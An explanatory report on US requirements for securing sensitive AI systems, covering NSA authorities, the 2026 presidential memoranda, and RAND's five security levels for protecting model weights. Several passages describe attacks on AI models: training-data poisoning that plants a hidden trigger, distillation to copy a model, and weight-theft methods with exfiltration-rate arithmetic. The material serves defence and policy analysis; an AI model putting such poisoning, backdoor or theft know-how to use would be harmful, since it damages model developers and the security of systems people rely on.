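# How a National Security Agency Secures Sensitive AI Systems: Requirements and Assessment

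## What is being protected, from whom, and by which agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications. Its director also sets technical security requirements for the computer systems that hold the US government's secrets or support its military operations. Since 2023 the agency has been extending this defensive work to artificial intelligence. This includes AI that works on classified material, as well as AI that handles nothing secret but that a foreign government would want to copy.

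The requirements for securing sensitive AI systems are spread across statutes, presidential memoranda, guidance papers, a certification scheme for contractors and a programme of model testing, most of them from 2024 to 2026. The NSA has not issued a single finished rulebook. These sources share a vocabulary much older than modern AI.

### National security systems and classified information

The term that matters most is "national security system". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), at section 3552 of title 44, an information system can qualify through what it does or through what it holds. It qualifies by function if it involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission. It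 qualifies by content if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. The operator may be a government agency, a contractor, or anyone else acting on an agency's behalf. The glossary entry NIST's *national security system* shows nearly the same wording across civilian and national security publications, so the line does not move much from one document to the next. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's civilian standards body.)

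A program that sorts intercepted radio traffic for analysts is a national security system, but the Army's ordinary payroll system is not, because the statute excludes routine administrative and business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. The exclusion applies only to systems that would otherwise qualify only because they are critical to a mission, so a personnel database that is always classified, such as a roster of undercover officers, is still a national security system.

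An AI chatbot is subject to the same test as any other software. A chatbot that drafts leave requests on an unclassified office network is not covered, but the same chatbot would be covered if it were installed on a Top Secret network.

Executive Order 13526 sets the classification levels. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, ties these levels to the damage that disclosure could do to national security. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Law or policy also requires agencies and their contractors to protect some unclassified information, called "controlled unclassified information".

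A classification level indicates how much damage a leak would do. To control who may read a document, agencies also use compartments, which are closed access lists for a particular source, method or programme. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to a compartment, so two analysts with the same clearance may have no right to see each other's files. An AI model that draws on both analysts' files could reveal one analyst's files to the other in an ordinary answer, without anyone having broken into the system.

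### What an AI system adds to the list

Federal law defines information security through three properties that also apply fairly well to AI. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. The NSA's AI security unit, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, describes the aim more loosely on its web page as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". It lists the things to protect as training data, training frameworks, models, the models' abilities and the whole development process.

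Most lists of what to protect in an AI system put the model's weights first. Weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware and train away its safeguards. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reports that the NSA called weights the essence of the system in its first AI guidance, from April 2024. Theft of weights is also unusually hard to undo because nobody can recall a stolen model, while an administrator can change a stolen password within minutes.

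An attacker can get part of the same benefit without access to the file by using distillation, which means sending a model many questions, collecting the answers and training another model on them. The copy is usually imperfect but may be good enough, and every query may have come through a paid account. Industrial Cyber reports that the 2024 guidance tells operators to watch for warning signs including high-frequency or repetitive inputs, which are roughly what a server would receive during crude distillation.

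In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. Suppose a model is learning to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, and an attacker adds pictures of missile launchers painted with a certain mark and labels the pictures "lorry". The model may pass all its ordinary tests and still miss any launcher with that mark.

The table lists the main things an AI system adds to ordinary software and what each kind of loss would mean. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a model searches while it answers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, and its credentials are the passwords and keys that let it do so.

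| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival runs the model and can remove its safeguards | An intruder edits the numbers, and the model errs or obeys a hidden trigger | The operator has no working model until it restores a clean copy |
| Training data | Secrets or personal records leak, and an attacker learns what the model has seen | Poisoned examples change the finished model's behaviour | The developer cannot retrain the model or trace a fault to its origin |
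| Training methods | A competitor reproduces the model's abilities without its weights | Tampered training code produces a model its developer did not intend | The developer cannot repeat or repair its own work |
| Prompts and outputs | Questions show what an analyst is working on, and answers disclose source material | Hidden instructions or altered answers mislead the user | Staff lose the tool in the middle of a task |
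| Retrieval stores | A query brings up files that the user has no right to read | A forged document turns into a confident answer | The model answers without current documents, or not at all |
| Agents' credentials | A thief acts with all the agent's permissions | An attacker widens the permissions, and logs no longer show who did what | The agent stops, perhaps halfway through a job |

Stolen credentials are an old problem that AI agents make worse, mostly by holding many credentials and working fast. A newer problem is that attackers can exploit both the outside text a model takes in and the text it returns, without breaching any file permissions. Securing the servers is necessary, but it does not address data poisoning or distillation.

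The public documents mostly treat foreign states as the attackers, such as China and Russia in Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Insiders are also a threat, since an employee with legitimate access does not need to break in. Paying customers are too, because they can copy a model's capabilities through distillation.

### Two meanings of "sensitive"

People call an AI system sensitive for two quite different reasons, and official documents do not always keep them apart.

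One reason an AI system may be sensitive is that it processes secrets. ISOO (2026) addressed this concern in its March notice on how agencies should handle classified and controlled unclassified information when they use AI tools. If an agency connects a free, public model to an archive of Top Secret cables, the system becomes highly sensitive because of the cables, the prompts and the answers. If the agency then trains the model further on those cables, the weights may retain traces of them, so it would be prudent to treat the new weights as secret too.

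The other reason is that the system itself is worth stealing. Gen. Timothy Haugh, then the NSA's director, had this partly in mind in 2024 when he spoke of protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly, in remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an order that commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (White House, 2026). *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of the same month directs those agencies to guard leading models and the data centres that run them.

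A commercial model can be worth stealing even if it never processes classified information. A company may have spent a fortune training it, and a hostile intelligence service may want it for finding software flaws, even though customers mostly use it for homework and spreadsheets. The statutory definition of a national security system depends on government functions and classified content, not on the value of the technology. Such a model, running on its developer's own servers for its developer's own customers, therefore falls outside the definition. Probably the largest gap in the arrangement is that the binding rules for national security systems do not apply to this model, so its protection has to come from the company's own precautions, from contracts, or from some other law.

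### Why the NSA, and who else

The NSA (2026) describes itself as the government's leader in cryptology, which it says includes both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The argument for keeping both in one agency is that people who break into foreign systems know how others would break into American ones, and that intercepted communications can show what an adversary is after. The drawback is that an agency that learns of a flaw in widely used software may prefer to exploit it secretly rather than have it fixed, and outsiders can rarely check which it chose.

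The director holds the defensive authority under the title of National Manager for national security systems. The current basis for that authority is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, of June 2026. It authorizes the National Manager to identify emerging threats, issue emergency directives and set minimum requirements for cryptography, according to New Kerala (2026).

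The NSA has a dedicated unit for AI, the AI Security Center, which Gen. Paul Nakasone, Haugh's predecessor, announced on 28 September 2023. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*, it was prompted by an NSA study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The centre is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with companies. It looks for weaknesses in AI systems and ways to counter them, works with industry, national laboratories and universities, and writes best practices. Its first publication was the 2024 guidance, issued jointly with two US agencies and with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

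The unit has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, presumably because of a presidential order. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026, telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and that for now the new term means whatever US law already defined as AI. The site menu on an NSA (2026) announcement about quantum computing still showed the unit's old name around the time of the order, but an NSA press release of 20 October used the new one. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still writing "AI".

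The centre's place inside the NSA is unsettled. Matishak (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency was replacing its directorates with five new bodies, including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. The sources could not say what would happen to the Collaboration Center.

Three other bodies recur throughout the subject:

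- The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) brings agencies together to issue binding rules for national security systems. The June memorandum re-established it, as Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, reported.
- NIST writes standards and guidelines for the rest of the federal government. The U.S. Code requires the White House budget office to coordinate that work with the NSA, among others, so that the civilian and national security standards complement each other as far as feasible.
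- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees the security of civilian agencies' networks. An earlier White House order confirms that authority and defines civilian agencies as those outside the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

### Three sets of rules

These bodies mostly express their requirements as controls, each of which is a single requirement that an assessor can check, such as multi-factor login or encrypted storage. A baseline is the default set of controls required for a system of a given sensitivity, which can then be adjusted to the system's circumstances. Each system belongs to one of three regimes, which determines its baseline and who checks it.

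The CNSS and the National Manager oversee national security systems. Under the June memorandum, the standards for these systems must meet or exceed NIST's, subject to an exception that involves the CNSS, according to the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). In a provision on the intelligence agencies' systems, Congress also requires the National Manager to re-evaluate and update the requirements at least every two years. The rules apply to national security systems whichever department runs them, including civilian ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the civilian systems will receive a defence commensurate with that of military and intelligence systems.

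Defence contractors have a separate regime for controlled unclassified information on their company networks, mainly the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security. The National Industrial Security Program, described in PubK's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, covers classified information that the government releases to a company. A contractor that runs a national security system for an agency must follow the national security rules for that system.

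Civilian agencies follow NIST's standards, under the oversight of the budget office and CISA, for everything that is not a national security system.

One AI company can easily fall under all three. It might run a model on a classified military network, keep controlled Pentagon documents on its office computers, and sell a chatbot to the Department of Education. Both the classified network and the chatbot could use the same weights, so a thief could get them by stealing whichever copy is less well guarded.

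## The laws and presidential orders that tell the NSA to write AI security rules

In December 2025 Congress told the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign governments, but set no deadline. The guidance could cover the commercial models that the binding rules leave out. In June 2026 President Trump issued two memoranda, one on AI in the military and intelligence agencies and one on the security of national security systems in general. Together they contain more than a dozen deadlines, nearly all of which have passed.

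### Section 6601: guidance against theft and sabotage

Section 6601 is part of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025. It amends an earlier law on the AI Security Center. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA's director must develop guidance to defend AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries", and the guidance must do three things:

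- identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity and on problems peculiar to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by states;
- identify the parts of the supply chain, the development process or the product's life cycle that would help an adversary build its own advanced AI, or let it compromise American systems, if it gained access to them;
- identify strategies by which AI technologies can "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from state cyber threats.

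The item on supply chains and development covers much more than model weights, including training methods. But the director's task in all three items is to identify things, so the NSA could satisfy them without writing any controls that an assessor could check.

The director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, researchers and companies, and may provide them with computing resources. Companies can decline to take part, which limits what the NSA can learn. Many of the vulnerabilities are inside a handful of private laboratories, and the NSA will mostly learn of them from what those laboratories choose to show it.

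The director must publish the guidance, but may do so at a classified level and decides which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it. There is a decent argument for limiting access, since a detailed list of weak points would also help attackers. But a small developer without cleared staff could not read a classified version, and outsiders could not judge its quality. The law sets no deadline for publishing the guidance.

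PubKGroup's *House Bill Would Task NSA With Developing AI Security Playbook* describes an earlier House proposal that would also have given the job to the NSA and that named China as the opponent. The enacted section does not use the word "playbook" or name any country, so it applies equally to theft by Russia or by a friendlier government that turned hostile.

### NSPM-11: faster adoption, with security conditions

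President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. Such a memorandum is an order to the executive branch that a later president can withdraw, as Trump did with NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI into use quickly. It applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role.

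Section 2(c) sets a general standard that the AI these agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance when conditions change, including to ones its makers didn't intend. People can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and can monitor and correct a controllable one.

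The same section says that no company or adversary may have the capability to disable, degrade or block an AI system that personnel depend on, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means". The word "capability" makes the requirement hard to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if it has promised not to, so a contract gives the government a remedy but doesn't remove the capability. An agency would probably have to run a copy on government-controlled hardware to do that, which creates another set of weights to guard. Repairs also take longer if a developer that finds a hidden trigger in its model must get approval before changing the deployed version.

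Both suppliers and the government can interrupt the service. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration. A clause binding Anthropic would not have helped much, because the administration imposed the restrictions.

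Four provisions call for more detailed rules:

- Under section 3(c), the CNSS and the White House budget office must issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. It should be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for other federal systems, such as the budget office's memorandum M-25-21.
- Section 3(d) promises a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues".
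- Section 5(e) comes closest to ordering the missing rulebook. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War (who heads the Pentagon) and the NSA's director must write a joint strategy for AI risk, with guidance that establishes baseline AI security practices for the whole enterprise.
- Section 5(f) requires standard methods for testing AI, including ways to verify that a high-security system conforms to its requirements and to keep it that way in service.

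It is unclear how much force the section 5(e) practices will have, though they will probably need a CNSS directive to bind the owners of national security systems. Section 5(e) tells the NSA's director to help write the practices under his authority as National Manager, but a week later Trump gave the CNSS most of the power to make permanent rules for those systems.

Other provisions concern where AI will run. Section 4(b) requires a roadmap for computing resources, which should include high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Section 4(f) requires the NSA and its partners to start joint exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several enclaves (networks kept separate from one another). Sharing would save agencies from building the same tool repeatedly, but it could also carry compartmented secrets from one agency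 to another. The public text has no rule on which models agencies may share.

### Objections to NSPM-11

The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objected mainly to Trump's removal of the framework that the Biden administration had published with NSM-25. That framework prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and in need of extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 makes a general commitment to constitutional rights and privacy law, but EPIC found little in it on how agencies should honour that commitment. EPIC also objected to the phrase "American citizens", because the same protections cover noncitizens who count as US persons.

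The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives the administration's reasons. It says NSM-25 was outdated, burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single vendors. It also describes civil liberties as non-negotiable and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting them. It does not specify what those officials have to check, so it does not really answer EPIC. The policy due under section 3(c) could restore some of the detail if it follows the civilian rules closely.

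EPIC's complaint is about how agencies use AI on people and is only loosely related to whether a foreign service can steal or sabotage a model. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an exchange between Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, is closer to the security question. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads the ban on kill switches as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. He also warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, so the standards depend heavily on the section 5(f) testing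 methods.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the fact sheet suggests. He doubts the implementation more than the text, because accountability to commanders works only if the people enforcing it respect outside checks. Rocco is more positive, presenting the directive in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* as a step towards modernising defence and intelligence institutions.

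### NSPM-12: who makes the rules for national security systems

NSPM-12, signed on 12 June 2026, settles who can turn AI security advice into an order, though it barely mentions AI. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs National Security Memorandum to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, the White House's purpose was a more unified approach to protecting critical government systems. To that end, Trump rescinded the 1990 directive and the 2022 memorandum (NSM-8) that the previous arrangement was based on.

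The rebuilt CNSS has four members: the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, and the Deputy National Manager, who represents the NSA's director. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Other officials, including the heads of the CIA and CISA, can recommend advisers. The NSA has only one of the four seats, but it provides the committee's permanent staff and so has a good deal of influence over drafting, though the Pentagon's chief information officer oversees the staff's work in coordination with the intelligence community's chief information officer.

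Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with every directive and standard the CNSS issues. The committee can also direct an agency to take "any lawful action" regarding a system's operation in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk.

The National Manager has a similar power to issue emergency orders. According to the White House text, he may use it when a known or suspected problem substantially threatens the security of these systems, or when intelligence shows that an adversary has the capability and intent to target them. The order goes to the head of the agency, through its chief information officer or another designated officer, and may cover systems that a contractor runs for the agency.

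If the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the software that several agencies use to run language models on classified networks, the National Manager could order those agencies to disconnect the software that same day. Only the CNSS could issue a standing rule requiring every agency to check such software before installing it.

Before that division, the National Manager issued binding operational directives, which were standing orders to agencies. Trump told the CNSS to decide which to keep and to write those into its own directives, after which the National Manager must rescind the originals. Emergency directives are exempt. The National Manager keeps his authority over cryptography and still runs a technical centre that evaluates and certifies the security of these systems. He now sets requirements through the CNSS for cross-domain solutions, the equipment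 that passes data between networks of different classification. He may examine an agency's systems for weaknesses, but only after advising its chief information officer.

NIST's standards are the minimum for national security systems "unless the CNSS provides otherwise", so a new NIST standard on AI security would apply to classified systems by default, even if the NSA had not written its own. The CNSS can adapt NIST's baselines, and the wording does not limit it to making them stricter. Outsiders may not learn of an exception, because the CNSS's guidance portal is meant for the owners and operators of these systems and runs partly on Secret and Top Secret networks.

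### What was due, and what has appeared

The table gives the deadlines that matter most for AI security, counted from the date of each memorandum. All the dates are in 2026.

| Provision | Product | Responsible | Due | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-12, 6(a) | Revised CNSS operating procedures | CNSS | 12 July | Not specified |
| NSPM-12, 6(b)(i) | Roadmap and policy priorities for the next year | CNSS | 11 August | Not specified |
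| NSPM-12, 6(c)(i) | Recommended standards for reporting incidents | National Manager | 11 August | Not specified |
| NSPM-11, 3(c) | Policy on AI use in national security systems | CNSS and budget office | 3 September | Not specified |
| NSPM-11, 3(d) | Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | None |
| NSPM-11, 4(b) | Roadmap for computing resources | President's science adviser and budget office | 3 September | Not specified |
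| NSPM-12, 6(b)(ii) | Decision on which National Manager directives to keep | CNSS | 10 September | Not specified |
| NSPM-12, 7(a)(ii) | Report on classified cloud services for civilian agencies | CNSS | 10 September | Not specified |
| NSPM-11, 4(c) | Security partnerships with willing companies | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | 3 October | Not specified |
| NSPM-11, 4(f) | Exchanges of data and models | Same four bodies | 3 October | Not specified |
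| NSPM-11, 5(e) | AI risk strategy and baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon, NSA | 3 October | After White House review |
| NSPM-11, 5(f) | Standard testing methods | Pentagon through the NSA, Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | After review, "where appropriate" |

By early December, there was no public sign of the baseline practices, the testing methods or the governance policy. The agencies may still have met their deadlines. The October deadlines were for preparing the practices and for submitting the testing methods to White House officials, who review both before any publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the documents are finished and under review, finished and classified, or late.

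In the meantime, the NSA published two useful related documents, though neither is the baseline that Trump ordered. In a September advisory with the FBI and CISA, it accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation of American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In October the NSA (2026) joined NIST and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for and manage AI incidents.

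### Orders for agencies, offers to companies

The binding requirements apply to government. Agencies must obey CNSS directives and the National Manager's emergency orders, and must inventory their national security systems every year. The budget office oversees civilian agencies' compliance, with help from the NSA.

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with AI suppliers that repeatedly act against the policies in section 2, including the ban on kill switches. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

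A company has much more freedom over how it protects its own models. Section 4(c) directs the NSA, through the AI Security Center, and its partners to form partnerships with "willing" companies against threats that include distillation. The help may consist of threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly experts attack a system, vetting of staff, shared research, better security for data centres and the kind of technical support defence contractors already get. A company can decline all of this help, and nothing in the section requires it to encrypt its models' weights or limit how many employees can copy them.

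Companies and individuals can come to feel obliged to join voluntary arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) raises the possibility that joining a reserve of private-sector AI experts, planned under another part of NSPM-11, might become an informal expectation of doing business with the Pentagon.

Reports from December 2026 suggest that something like this may already be happening. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the laboratories to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it, but it was unclear whether all of them paused. VandeHei also wrote that the administration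 had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but he did not name the models or his sources. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, described possible rules that would require security clearances for people doing sensitive AI work on cryptography and give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking results.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the laboratories against foreign services that target their "models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The quoted remarks do not address the individual proposals. The NSA would need another legal basis to impose them, because Section 6601 provides for voluntary collaboration, NSPM-11 provides for willing partners, and the National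 Manager's authority over cryptography under NSPM-12 concerns national security systems, not private research.

### The intelligence bill for 2027

Congress may put some of these arrangements into law, where a later president could not withdraw them by memorandum. The Senate's intelligence committee reported the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 20 May 2026, before Trump signed either memorandum. Four of its sections bear directly on AI security, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) explains:

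- Section 701 would create a three-year pilot in which the AI Security Center helps share intelligence and threat information with leading AI developers.
- Section 703 would require a review of whether the intelligence agencies' access controls are adequate for AI agents, as well as policy guidance on using agents.
- Section 704 would have the AI Security Center open a test-bed to company and academic researchers, including for tests of models before deployment.
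- Section 710 would make the NSA's director evaluate how well the Vulnerabilities Equities Process identifies flaws in AI. Through this process the government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use.

Section 710 touches on the conflict of interest that arises when one agency both attacks and defends, but it would have the NSA examine a process in which it has a large stake. The pilot in section 701 overlaps with the partnerships in NSPM-11, but would give them a basis in law for three years.

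The bill was on the Senate calendar when the committee published its report on 5 August and recommended that the Senate pass it. The intelligence acts for 2025 and 2026 both became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, and this one may well do the same.

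## Protecting model weights: RAND's five security levels

Congress and the White House have told the NSA to identify threats to AI models, but neither has said publicly how much protection would keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing one. The most detailed public answer comes from RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop a stronger class of attacker than the level below it.

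The scale has no legal force. RAND calls it neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company cannot be certified at SL3 as it can under CMMC. But RAND did draw on government rules. SL3 includes NIST's requirements for controlled unclassified information on contractors' systems, SL4 includes the controls for the most sensitive unclassified government cloud services, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of compartmented Top Secret information.

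### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These methods include exploiting out-of-date software, cracking passwords, bribery, bugging equipment and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, usually assuming the target was a technology company with only basic defences. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it protects against.

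| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security tests |
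| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Few central copies, restricted interfaces, two-person approval of sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, no personal devices near the machines |
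| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, armed guards, hardware that cannot release the weights |

Each level includes everything below it. State agencies appear in two rows because RAND distinguishes between operations that a leading agency can run more than 100 times a year and the few that a government cares about most. Section 6601 refers only to "nation-state adversaries", so the NSA could write its guidance for either kind of operation, although the attackers' budgets for the two differ by a factor of 100.

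States also hold stocks of software flaws that the makers don't know about, so RAND doesn't rely on any single defence. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore a compromise between these views, and RAND did not test them on real systems.

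### Fewer copies and narrower access

A company must know where its weights are to protect them. At SL2, it monitors copies across its network and keeps weights off laptops. At SL3, it keeps them in a small number of central locations, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make full copies.

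SL3 also stops authorised staff from reading the weights directly. They work through an interface, and RAND describes three kinds:

- Staff can call a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer.
- Researchers can run any code they like on a secure server that sends out very little data.
- Engineers can work freely with the weights on computers in an isolated room, if no electronic device enters or leaves it.

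The reviewed functions need care because even one that looks harmless can expose the weights. If a function returns a single weight on request, a short script could call it a trillion times and assemble the whole model. A researcher who can choose how to score the model's errors could also extract the weights, though less directly.

Many existing research tools fail all three tests because they need full access to the weights. These tools include popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. SL3 would therefore slow down some work on making models safer. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

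### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large, and a company can exploit that by restricting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, an intruder could copy it in about 4.4 hours and finish overnight, before the staff arrived. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take about 185 days. The security team would have six months to notice, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

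But a thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND warns that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, which would cut the example model to half a terabyte and the slow transfer to 46 days. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Transferring a quarter of the compressed copy would take less than 12 days. RAND therefore advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

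At SL4 the company enforces the limit in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more, and applies it to every connection out of the protected area. RAND suggests a total of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the 2-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, an average of about 25 kilobits per second. At that rate, even the compressed copy would take five years to transfer out. With RAND's tenfold safety margin, the allowance falls to 10 gigabytes a year.

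But the model's legitimate answers leave through the same connections. A language model produces text in tokens, which are pieces of words averaging roughly four bytes each. An allowance of 100 gigabytes a year comes to about 800 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a few dozen simultaneous conversations, and a popular chatbot needs far more. The company could run many protected sites, each with its own allowance, but a thief who broke into several of them could take a different part of the model from each.

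This arithmetic may explain why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful, with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful. Both views could be right about different systems, because a research cluster that sends out small results can operate under a tight limit but a public service probably cannot.

At SL3, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher who runs their own code. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to steal the compressed copy of the example model, but 50 working together would need only ten months. RAND therefore recommends a firm cap on the number of people with a quota.

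An output limit cannot stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since 2 terabytes fits on a drive smaller than a phone. It also cannot stop an intruder from using stolen access to run the model where it is, or from sending in altered weights to sabotage it. It works badly for small models, and RAND concedes that the approach may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous.

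### Encryption in storage and in use

Encryption protects a stored file well as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. From SL2 upwards, a company keeps its keys in a dedicated management system and encrypts the weights whenever it moves them. But a processor normally has to decrypt weights before it can compute with them, so they are readable in memory while the model is running, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them.

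Confidential computing deals with this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed area of the processor. At SL4, RAND wants it to work as follows:

1. The sealed area generates an encryption key that never leaves it.
2. The company encrypts the weights with that key, so a copy of the file is useless on any other machine.
3. The sealed area accepts only code that the company has specified, audited and signed in advance.
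4. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer and nothing else.

Even an administrator with complete control over the rest of the server should then be unable to read the weights. The protection fails if either the chip or the signed code has a flaw. In mid-2024, RAND found overwhelming support for confidential computing among its experts, but it judged the technology for AI chips not yet ready for production. The versions available then did not protect against an attacker with physical access to the chip.

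These recommendations are voluntary for a company's own servers, but national security systems have binding rules for encryption. CNSS Policy 15 (CNSSP 15) requires those systems to use NSA-approved algorithms, currently the CNSA 2.0 set. The rules apply to model weights on such a system as they do to any other data. A framework that Congress has ordered for Pentagon contractors could bring some commercial developers closer to the same standard.

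CNSA 2.0 responds to the risk that quantum computers could one day break much of today's encryption. The methods that computers use to exchange keys and sign software are much more vulnerable than AES with 256-bit keys, the cipher used to encrypt large stored files. An attacker who recorded an encrypted transfer of weights between two data centres could later recover the key with a quantum computer and decrypt the weights. An attacker who could forge signatures might get a sealed processor to accept code that releases the weights.

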